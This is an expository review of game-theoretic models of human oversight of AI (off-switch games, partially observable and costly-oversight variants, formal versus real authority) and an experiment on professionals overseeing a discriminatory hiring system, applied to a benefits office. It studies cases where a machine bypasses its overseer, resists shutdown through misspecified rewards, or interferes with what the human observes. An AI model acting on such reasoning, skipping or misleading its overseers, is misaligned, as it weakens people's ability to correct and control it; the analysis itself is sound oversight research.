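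*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the most that using it can reduce expected loss. Its marginal value is the further reduction it makes possible when added to the information already at hand. The paper applies this to the advice an AI system gives a human, but the same calculation works for what a human adds to a system. The 255 units are the marginal value of the file check.

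The marginal value of information, meaning what it adds to what is already known, can be larger than its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease, where neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis is enough by itself to justify treatment, but the two together are. Testing officials and software separately may therefore reveal little about what either contributes to the pair.

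### The off-switch game

In the calculation so far, every case reaches the official. In another group of models, the machine chooses whether to ask, and deference means choosing to wait and let the human decide. Interest in these models began with the worry that an advanced AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

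*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to one decision. The machine has a single action available, which is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0. The machine's objective is the human's payoff, an arrangement game theorists call a common payoff.

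A rational human lets the machine proceed when U is positive and stops it, for a value of 0, when U is negative. Waiting for the human's decision therefore has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be lower than E[U], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off. It is strictly higher than both if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. So the machine has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the human's decision depends on information the machine lacks.

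*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob can be 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

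That thin margin matters when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also derive a formula for the machine's gain from waiting when its uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

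Here π is the probability that the human approves the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human contradicts the machine's best guess. The first term is the gain from waiting for a human whose answers depend on how good the action is, and the second is the loss from being contradicted by someone whose answers don't. Waiting changes nothing if an official approves everything the software favours, because both terms are zero. It does harm if the official rejects files at random, because only the second term remains.

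Neth adds errors to the second hotel example. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε passes about 1.2%. Few human reviewers are wrong that rarely, but the threshold is so low because Rob was already nearly certain. By the same calculation, with the first range of −40 to 60, Alice can be wrong up to about 31% of the time before asking stops being worthwhile.

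Neth thinks the more serious problem is that the machine's deference now depends on its initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game appealed to researchers partly because they would not have to specify human preferences correctly, but specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. A machine with strange beliefs could ignore people while being confidently wrong.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, under which free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update correctly on new information. But even a machine that meets both conditions may refuse to defer, because deferring would bind it to Alice's answer, while only learning the answer would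 leave it able to overrule her. With a 2% error rate, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

Later versions of the off-switch game have mostly changed how the human is modelled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats human irrationality as random, but Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that its irrational human acts to make their own payoff as low as possible. In their model, the human is rational within limits and struggles to tell apart two options of similar value. They find that the machine still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

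In all these models, the human's advantage is knowing what they want. This describes the benefits office poorly, because the law largely settles what the office should want and the doubt is about facts concerning the claimant. The software also has private information (anything one player observes and the other doesn't), because it has compared bank records that the official has no time to read. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave differences in information about the world out of their model, though they acknowledge in a footnote that human and machine may have such differences and that a machine without some key fact could choose a course the human knows to be disastrous.

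### When each side sees part of the facts

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, put it in. Their game has four steps.

1. Chance picks a state of the world from a known distribution. The human and the machine each receive an observation that depends on the state. The observations may differ, and neither need reveal the whole state.
2. The machine acts, waits for the human, or switches itself off.
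3. If the machine waited, the human either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

A policy is a plan that assigns a move to every observation a player might receive. Garber and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs, the plans for the human and the machine that together produce the highest expected payoff. The two players act as if they had agreed on their plans beforehand and then gone to separate rooms.

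Their first example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system with equal probability. Only the human knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be "legacy" code that works on version 1.0 or "modern" code that works on version 2.0. Only the machine knows which type it has. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code does little harm on version 2.0. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields the following payoffs:

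| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter. If the machine decides alone, it runs legacy code, because running it either gains 3 or loses 1. Running modern code either gains 5 or loses 5, which averages zero, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 whether or not the machine runs modern code.

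If the machine always waits, the human decides without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, approving would gain 3 or lose 5, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, approving would lose 1 or gain 5, so the human approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best plan is for the machine to run legacy code without asking and wait for the human only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The pair now also gains the 3 units from running legacy code on version 1.0, which a human who could not see the code would have refused. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

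The human in this game is rational, knows something important and shares the machine's goal, yet under the best plan the machine still bypasses the human half the time. That could not happen in the original off-switch game, where the machine had no private information. The best plan also includes a mistake that the human could have prevented. On version 2.0, the machine runs legacy code, which the human would have known was useless if told the code's type.

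A single message would remove the difficulty. If the machine could show the type of code on the screen, it could wait every time, and the human would approve only the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of 2. Or the human could type in the version number and let the machine decide. Garber and colleagues prove that when one player can communicate everything it observed, the other can safely make every decision. But this is of limited help where the software draws on thousands of records and the official has a few minutes per file. Garber and colleagues also show that when the machine can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more to the set can make it wait less often in the best plan.

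### Redundant observations

In the File Deletion Game, each player observes something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues also examine cases where only one player does. A player's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state of the world to what the other player already observes. Formally, the machine's observations O<sup>A</sup> are redundant when they are independent of the state S given the human's observations O<sup>H</sup>. For example, a blurred copy of a document that the other player sees clearly is redundant, even though the two observations differ.

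If the machine's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine always waits. This extends the original off-switch result to a human who doesn't know everything. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine never waits. In both cases, the player with redundant observations has no information that could correct the other player's mistakes, so the other player may as well decide.

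The official who sees only a score and the reasons for it has redundant observations, so in the model nothing is lost if the software acts alone. The official who approved all 1,000 recommendations is a numerical example of this result. Once the official calls the claimant and learns of an employer's mistake, the official's observations are no longer redundant, and the proposition no longer applies.

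This result assumes that both players make perfect use of what they observe, which real software doesn't. Suppose an official looks at the same wage records as the software and notices that someone entered a payment twice. The official's observations are redundant, because redundancy concerns only what the players observe, but the official has still caught an error. A human can therefore help by having better evidence or by reasoning better about the same evidence, and the proposition covers only the first. Experiments are needed to measure how often officials reason better than the software about shared evidence.

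*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether experts' decisions contain information about the outcome beyond an algorithm's inputs. The test pairs cases with nearly identical inputs, then repeatedly swaps the experts' decisions at random within each pair. If the experts were using only those inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit clearly better, the experts must have used something else.

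They applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals have a standard risk score with nine inputs. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflected information the score lacked. This result undermines a common argument for automation, that whichever of the human and the machine is more accurate should make the decision.

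Alur and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary for human and machine together to outperform either alone. Passing is not sufficient, since someone still has to find a way to combine the two judgments. Failing could mean that the experts had no further evidence, or that they had it and didn't use it.

### Waiting as a message

When the machine in the File Deletion Game follows the best plan, it asks the human only if the code is modern. A human who knows the plan can therefore infer the type of code from being asked. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. It arises from selective referral, which means sending only some cases to a human. If the machine referred every case, a referral would convey no information.

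In that game, a human who inferred nothing from the referral would still refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The referral would matter if legacy code on version 1.0 gained 7 instead of 3. A human on version 1.0 who drew no conclusion from being asked would then see an even chance of gaining 7 or losing 5, and would approve. But the machine asks only about modern code, so approval would crash the computer every time.

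A human who understands what the referral implies refuses on version 1.0, and the expected payoff is (7 − 1 + 5)/4 = 2.75. A human who ignores it approves on both versions, so the gains and losses from modern code cancel out, and the expected payoff is 1.5. Both humans have the same evidence about the computer and differ only in whether they consider why the machine has consulted them.

The same mistake is easy to make in the benefits office. Suppose the software decides the clear cases itself and refers the rest to an official, and 30% of its recommendations on the referred cases are wrong. An official who has no evidence of their own should then reject all of these recommendations, because 30% is well above the one-in-six threshold. But an official who remembers only the overall error rate of 10% would approve them all and lose 80 units for every 100 referred files.

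### A better-informed human may be consulted less

If a machine should always wait for a human who knows everything it knows, one might expect that giving the human more information would make the machine wait more. Garber and colleagues prove that this can be false. In their second example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the machine has code of type A or type B, also with equal probability. The payoffs for running the code are as follows:

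| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. In the best plan, the machine always waits. The human refuses if the version begins with 1, because the average payoff in that case is negative, and approves version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Then the human sees the full version number. In the new best plan, the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. The machine waits only with type B and runs type A without asking. The extra information raises the expected payoff to 4/3, but the machine now consults the human in half the cases instead of all of them.

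With type A, the less-informed human blocked both versions of 1 and allowed only the gain of 3. The better-informed human approves on version 1.1 because this gains 3 when the code is type B, but the same approval loses 2 when the code is type A. Adding up the type A column, waiting now yields only −2 + 3 = 1, while acting without asking yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The human's answers have improved for type B but become worse for type A, so the machine stops asking about type A.

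Restricting what the machine sees doesn't reliably make it wait more either. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. It doesn't know whether the programmer is a novice, who always benefits, or an expert, who benefits only if there are many bugs. When the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

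Garber and colleagues show that better observations for either side never lower the payoff of the best plan, but they can make the machine wait more or less often. The number of referrals is therefore a poor measure of how much a human contributes, since in the three-version example the human contributes more in the version with fewer referrals.

### The human who ignores what a referral implies

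The guarantee that information never hurts depends on the human taking the machine's plan into account. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores the plan and approves any action that looks good on average given what the human has observed, as if the machine had made no choice. They call this human "A-unaware" because A is their label for the machine. They think this model of people is more realistic, citing experiments in which players who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead.

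Informing this human further can lower the payoff. In the example that proves it, the human may observe the row and the machine observes the column, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the human can tell only whether the row is 3. The payoffs from approval in rows 1 and 2 average slightly more than zero, so the human approves unless the row is 3. The machine responds by waiting in column A and switching itself off in column B, where approval would do more harm than good. The expected payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

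If the human can now see the exact row, they approve the action only in row 1. They refuse it in row 2 because it either gains 2 or loses 3 there, which is negative on average. The machine's best response is to wait in both columns, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

A human who paid attention to the machine's choice would not have lost anything. The two could have kept to the earlier plan, in which the machine asks only in column A, and the human in row 2 could have concluded that approval was worth 2. The human who ignores referrals considers a loss of 3 that the machine would already have prevented, so better information about the case has made this human more cautious where caution is unnecessary.

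As Garber and colleagues point out, a machine that could choose what such a human sees might have an incentive to show less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a wider class of games, where the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally. This is unsettling, because an assistant that shares the human's goals would be hiding evidence for the human's benefit. Improving the machine's own observations is safer in this respect. If the human ignores referrals, better observations for the machine never lower the payoff, because the machine can treat the human's habits as a fixed part of its environment.

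Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling a different mistake. In their model, the human reads the AI's recommendation but treats it as independent of their own evidence, even when both come partly from the same source. A doctor might see a worrying blood test, then see an AI warning based on the same test, and count the test twice. How much harm this does depends on how much the two sets of evidence overlap. When the overlap is low, the doctor benefits from the AI. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse, and only a much stronger one makes them better. When it is high, giving the doctor the AI's advice is never best, and either the doctor or the AI should decide alone.

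One human infers too little from the machine's behaviour and the other infers too much. Both may have good evidence and no prejudice for or against machines, but they misunderstand how their evidence relates to the machine's. Warning people about automation bias might help with double counting, but it could make the first error worse if it taught officials to judge each file as though the software had never processed it.

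### What the models assume

The results rest on strong assumptions, most of which Garber and colleagues state. The most important is that the human and the machine share a payoff, so a machine that bypasses the human does so for the human's benefit, not to save money or close files quickly. Garber and colleagues also warn that most mathematical payoff functions can't express complex human preferences, so even the plan with the highest shared payoff may not be the one people would want.

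The model also assumes that waiting and then getting approval yields the same payoff as acting at once, which is not true when the overseer is an official with forty files to review. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original off-switch result depends on this assumption. Later models, including *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), add penalties for asking or for overseeing.

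The game lasts for one round, so the human can't learn from earlier referrals, nor the machine from earlier refusals. Over many rounds an official might discover which files the software tends to send, but only if someone later reports which decisions were right. Both players also know the rules, including how likely each state is and what each player could have observed. When waiting serves as a message, it depends heavily on this assumption. Even a rational official can't infer anything from a file's arrival if no one has explained why some files arrive and others don't.

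Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard even when the rules are known, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But it is easy to compute the behaviour of the human who ignores referrals and the machine's best response to it. Real offices are probably closer to this second situation, with officials who judge each file on its face and software tuned to their habits.

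The counterintuitive examples prove only that certain effects are possible. Garber and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce those effects, and the examples don't show how often similar ones occur outside the model. The results on redundant observations are stronger because they hold for every set of payoffs in the game.

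## Models in which review is costly or warnings are not believed

In the off-switch games described so far, there is no penalty for consulting the human. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop this assumption in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of games, including the original off-switch game, in which a machine shares a human's goal but has to learn what that goal is. Freedman and Gleave call a machine corrigible if it gives the human a chance to switch it off before it acts.

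Answering takes time and effort, and the machine has to wait, so it should ask only when the answer is worth the effort and delay. In Neth's hotel example, asking Alice gained Rob 8 units when the booking was worth between −40 and 60, but only 0.5 units when it was worth between −10 and 90. If the trouble of answering each question takes away 1 unit of value for Alice, Rob should still ask in the first case but book without asking in the second. In the second case, Alice gets a hotel she doesn't want one time in ten, but booking without asking is still the best plan by her own standards.

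Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. The robot would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. They hesitate to call a robot incorrigible just for sometimes skipping the question, since it would still shut down if told to.

The burden of review is hard to avoid because the obvious way to reduce human error increases it. People judge long, complicated plans badly, so Freedman and Gleave suggest asking them only about small steps they can judge well. But the number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the task. A benefits office faces the same choice between asking an official to approve a whole fraud investigation, which is hard to judge, and asking about every step, which takes much longer.

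Playing more than one round causes a separate problem. A machine that proposes something harmful and is told to switch off may have a better proposal for the next round, so it has a reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, published by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati in October 2025, builds these costs into a game with many rounds. At each step, an AI agent whose behaviour is already fixed proposes an action. The agent can "play" (carry out the action) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

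| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Machine asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human can intervene only when the machine requests oversight. They chose this rule to represent systems so autonomous that forcing an intervention would be infeasible or too expensive. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers more formal power, because they must be able to override or stop a system whether or not it requests oversight. But an official who sees only the files that the software refers is in much the same position as the human in the game.

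The main guarantee concerns a machine that switches from asking to playing at one step. Under two conditions, if the switch does not make the machine worse off, it does not make the human worse off either.

- The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that a single function, the potential, tracks both players' incentives: whenever one player alone changes plan, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does.
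- The human must not benefit separately from being asked. The human's expected payoff equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the machine's plan, and the remainder must not fall when the machine plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

If playing does not lower the machine's payoff, it does not lower the potential. By assumption, it does not lower the remainder either. The human's payoff is the sum of the potential and the remainder, so it cannot fall.

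The second condition might fail in a benefits office, because asking an official may have a value of its own. Officials may need regular cases to keep their skills, and claimants may value a human decision for its own sake.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same payoff, but then the guarantee is close to a truism. Overman and Bayati also construct a game with different payoffs, in which the human can only shut the system down and only the human's payoff falls when the machine consults them. The construction requires the action to be worth at least as much to the human as to the machine. This excludes the case a regulator would worry about most, in which the machine gains more from the action than the human does.

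If the payoffs differ only slightly, a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose each player's payoff per step differs from a shared payoff by at most κ, and the players discount future payoffs by a factor of γ per step. If the machine benefits from switching to playing, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from the switch. With γ = 0.99, this is 400κ, so the bound permits quite a large loss over a long task.

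Overman and Bayati tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an AI agent uses software tools. In one, the user wants a smart lock to admit everyone invited to a party by email, and the agent might misread the guest list or grant access with no end time. After training, the agent asked at more than 99% of the risky steps and about 4% of the safe ones. But a language model played the human, and in these scenarios overseeing a risky step always prevented the violation. The test therefore shows that two programs can learn when to consult each other, but not whether a person would notice a wrong name on the list. The theory doesn't address this either, because it assumes that both players know the state of the world.

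### A warning the operator does not believe

Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (July 2026) keeps the choices of the Oversight Game but gives each player private information. The human's private information is how much she values each possible outcome, and the machine's is whether its proposal is dangerous.

Tong's main example is a warehouse where a floor operator with no training in robotics supervises a robot arm. The robot proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf. Its sensors may show that a shelf bracket is damaged and that the movement will bring the stack down. The operator can't read the sensors, and sees only what happens afterwards:

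| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal retrieval, instability later | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Retrieval 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |

The retrieval is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Stopping the robot yields 0, so she trusts it.

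Now suppose the bracket is damaged. An operator who still relies on her figure of +49 would approve the retrieval if asked, so asking would lead to the same accident and lower the payoff by another 100 units. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the stack falls. This happens even though neither player is careless or biased, both want the same outcome, and the operator can stop the robot whenever it asks.

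She would act differently if she were slightly more worried. If q is her estimate of the chance of danger, she is indifferent when 430(1 − q) = 840q, which gives q = 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Below that she trusts the robot, and above it she stops any retrieval the robot asks about. (Tong assumes here that overseeing costs her nothing beyond the request. Any further cost would raise the threshold.)

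The average payoff can be higher when damage is more common, because the operator is then worried enough to act on a request. If 40% of the brackets were damaged, she would expect a payoff of −78 from a retrieval and would stop any that was referred to her. The robot would then have a reason to ask when it found damage, and the average payoff would be 0.6 × 430 − 0.4 × 100 = 218, compared with 49 at the lower rate of damage.

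The threshold disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found danger. A request then raises her estimate from 30% to certainty. She compares −840 with 0 and stops the retrieval, however low her estimate was before.

Whether a believed request is worth making depends on what the robot knows about the operator. In Tong's example, the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want a dangerous retrieval stopped. Otherwise, she would let it go ahead even if she knew of the danger. A request about a damaged bracket saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and costs 100, for a gain of 320. The robot should ask about a damaged bracket as long as the chance that she would want the retrieval stopped exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. Damage occurs in 30% of cases, so the average gain over all proposals is 0.3 × 320 = 96. If damage were rarer, this average would be smaller, but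 the decision to ask would not change.

The robot in this example never raises a false alarm, but the arrangement could tolerate some. Each false alarm uses up the 100 units spent on asking and, half the time, stops a retrieval worth 430, so it loses 315 units on average. At that rate, the gain of 96 disappears once the robot asks about roughly 44% of the sound brackets. About half of its requests would still be genuine, so a rational operator should still act on them, although alert fatigue might have set in long before. If the robot asked about every bracket, she would learn nothing from a request and would go back to approving, with an expected payoff of +49.

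Tong suggests that a request might not be believed because nobody has explained what it means, because the operator has grounds to doubt it, or because the interface doesn't present it as a warning. The last could happen in the benefits office if a file that the software referred because of a doubtful record arrived as number 23 of 40 and looked like all the others. An official who ignores the referral makes the same mistake as the human in Garber and colleagues' game who ignores the machine's plan. In Tong's model, the mistake also removes the machine's reason to refer the next doubtful file.

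In the model, the robot can only ask or not ask, so it can't report the damaged bracket. A written message would have the same problem as asking if the operator had no reason to believe it, but a photograph of the bracket might work because she could check it herself.

### What the operator learns over time

So far the operator's estimate has stayed at 30%. Over repeated rounds she can learn, and Tong analyses two ways this might happen, assuming the danger stays the same from round to round.

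In the first, the robot keeps acting without asking and the operator watches the results. In the warehouse, she needs to see only one dangerous retrieval. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves there is danger, because neither happens with a sound bracket. Even the mildest outcome, a normal retrieval followed by instability, is twice as likely with a damaged bracket and raises her estimate of the danger from 30% to 46%. The average loss from learning this way is 840 units.

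Learning takes much longer when the results are less informative. If both dangerous and safe proposals can produce every outcome, Tong shows that the expected number of rounds, E[τ], before the operator's estimate passes the threshold satisfies

L/η ≤ E[τ] ≤ (L + M)/η

L is the distance from her first estimate to the threshold in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety). η is the average amount by which one outcome moves her log-odds towards the truth, and M is the most that one outcome can move them in that direction. Suppose she saw only complaints, which followed 6% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones. Her estimate would then take between about 180 and 360 rounds on average to rise from 30% to 34%, and the harm would continue throughout. A benefits official who seldom hears how a case ended is closer to this situation than to the warehouse.

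The second way is for the robot to ask whenever it knows of danger, even though the operator will not listen yet. Tong assumes that she chooses between trusting and overseeing before she sees the request, and responds to it only from the next round. The first dangerous retrieval therefore goes ahead, with a loss of 840 plus 100 for the request. From then on she stops every dangerous proposal, and the only loss in each round is the 100 for asking. If she responded at once, she would avoid the initial loss of 840.

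If the chance that the operator would want a dangerous retrieval stopped exceeds 100/(840γ), this plan is better than never asking, despite the delay. With γ = 0.9, that threshold is about 13%, barely more than the 12% needed when she responds immediately.

Tong leaves open how the plan compares with waiting for the overseer to learn from results. In the warehouse, asking in the first round seems to waste 100 units, since she will learn the same thing from the first accident. Asking would be far more valuable where she sees only complaints, because one request would tell her what she would otherwise need hundreds of harmful rounds to learn. But this works only if she knows that the robot asks only about dangerous proposals. If nobody has told her that, even a long series of requests may not change her mind.

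### Formal and real authority

Before anyone modelled off switches, economists had described people who have the right to decide but too little information to use it well. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who can overrule a subordinate at any time has formal authority, but if the superior knows too little to do so sensibly, the subordinate has real authority.

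In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior gains B from their own favourite project and αB on average from the subordinate's favourite, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. The superior learns the value of the projects with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the best project. An uninformed superior does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is worth something on average and a project chosen blindly could be disastrous.

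If the superior is the benefits official and the subordinate is the software, the model also explains why the official might stay uninformed. The superior gains (1 − αe)B by becoming informed, before subtracting the effort required. With B = 100, this is 51 units if α and e are both 0.7, but only about 10 if both are 0.95. An official therefore gains less by investigating as the software improves. A rational official will then investigate less, which might look exactly like automation bias to an observer.

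Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's projects and approves more bad projects. When a decision is urgent, the superior makes only a cursory check before approving. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives and then have little choice but to approve it.

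They also argue that a firm does best when it overloads its managers somewhat. Subordinates work harder to find good projects if they know the boss is too busy to overrule them. This argument doesn't apply to software, which does not lose motivation when an official rejects its output. The office therefore gets all the drawbacks of overload without any extra effort.

In one variant, an uninformed superior can still use formal authority well. Suppose one of the projects that interest the subordinate would harm the superior, and the subordinate has hard information, which the superior can verify. The superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. An official could likewise refuse to stop a claimant's payments until someone produces the original wage record. The official would need to know which document to demand, but not what it will show.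 This is a better use of a veto than guessing which scores are wrong, provided that managers allow the delay.

### A machine or firm with an interest in not asking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate may prefer a different project from the superior. Information that helps the superior investigate also makes the superior more likely to choose a project other than the one the subordinate prefers. If their interests differ enough, the subordinate withholds it. Giving the superior the right to decide can therefore reduce what the superior finds out.

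Tong's model excludes this problem because the robot and the operator share a payoff. The robot stays silent only because asking would be useless, so making its requests credible is enough to fix the silence. With a real system, the deployer pays for the overseer's time, while other people may suffer most of the harm.

In the warehouse example, suppose the firm that configures the robot bears the full 100-unit cost of each request but only part of the 840 units of damage. If the operator has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous retrieval, the firm gains from having the robot ask only if it bears more than 200 of the 840 units, or about 24%. Below that, the firm would do better to set the robot never to ask, even if the operator would believe every request. A better interface would not help, but making the firm liable for more of the damage might.

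A firm could also benefit from asking too often. If an official's approval shifts the blame for a wrong decision, the firm might refer every case, even without a particular reason for doubt. The official would then have only the software's average record to go on, and would approve most cases. None of these models includes a benefit from shifting blame.

Even a machine whose goal matches the human's interests may not consult the human, because it may not detect its own error. Unlike Tong's robot, which always detects a damaged bracket, the fraud software has no sign that a wage record is duplicated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function, the formula that specifies the machine's goal, remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

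Tong's operator also has no evidence of her own about the bracket. Her private information is about what she wants, so the model can't represent an official who has phoned a claimant and learned a fact the software lacks. A model of the benefits office would need to include the human's private facts from Garber and colleagues' game, Tong's cost of asking, and an employer that decides how many calls the official has time to make.

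## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Experiments can measure how well people use evidence, which researchers set themselves when they build a model. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment on the assumption behind Article 14. It tested whether professionals who were free to reject a discriminatory system's advice would do so.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory system

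For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first needed applicants whose real performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan in experimental currency, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the sums to measure how good a worker each applicant was and the repayment to measure how good a borrower they were.

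The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and a score from an interview questionnaire. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human-resources (HR) and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair system's advice and 477 had the generic system's. Everyone saw all six characteristics of both applicants. Those with a system also saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay, a few euros on average, depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

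The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The systems still influenced them enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working alone favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair system and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

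Gaudeul and colleagues seem right to conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Its users knew that it discriminated and could reject its advice with one click, but their choices still shifted in its direction. A later summary by the Centre's EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), suggests that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares professionals who had a system with professionals who had none, not with the system acting alone. On its own, the generic system would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time. Its users picked that applicant only slightly more than half the time, so they presumably reduced its discrimination a good deal, but they reduced the effect of the fair system's advice just as much.

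The professionals had enough information about the system's bias, but they knew nothing about the applicants that the generic system had not already used, so in the terms of the off-switch models their observations were redundant. Users of the fair system could see two extra facts, gender and nationality, but a fair reviewer should ignore both.

The way participants were paid makes the result harder to read as a failure to notice discrimination. The experiment rewarded hiring the best worker, and most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time than they did with their own choices. A recruiter who accepted the generic system's advice may have been trying to hire the best worker. Real employers reward the same thing, so this is not exactly a flaw in the experiment.

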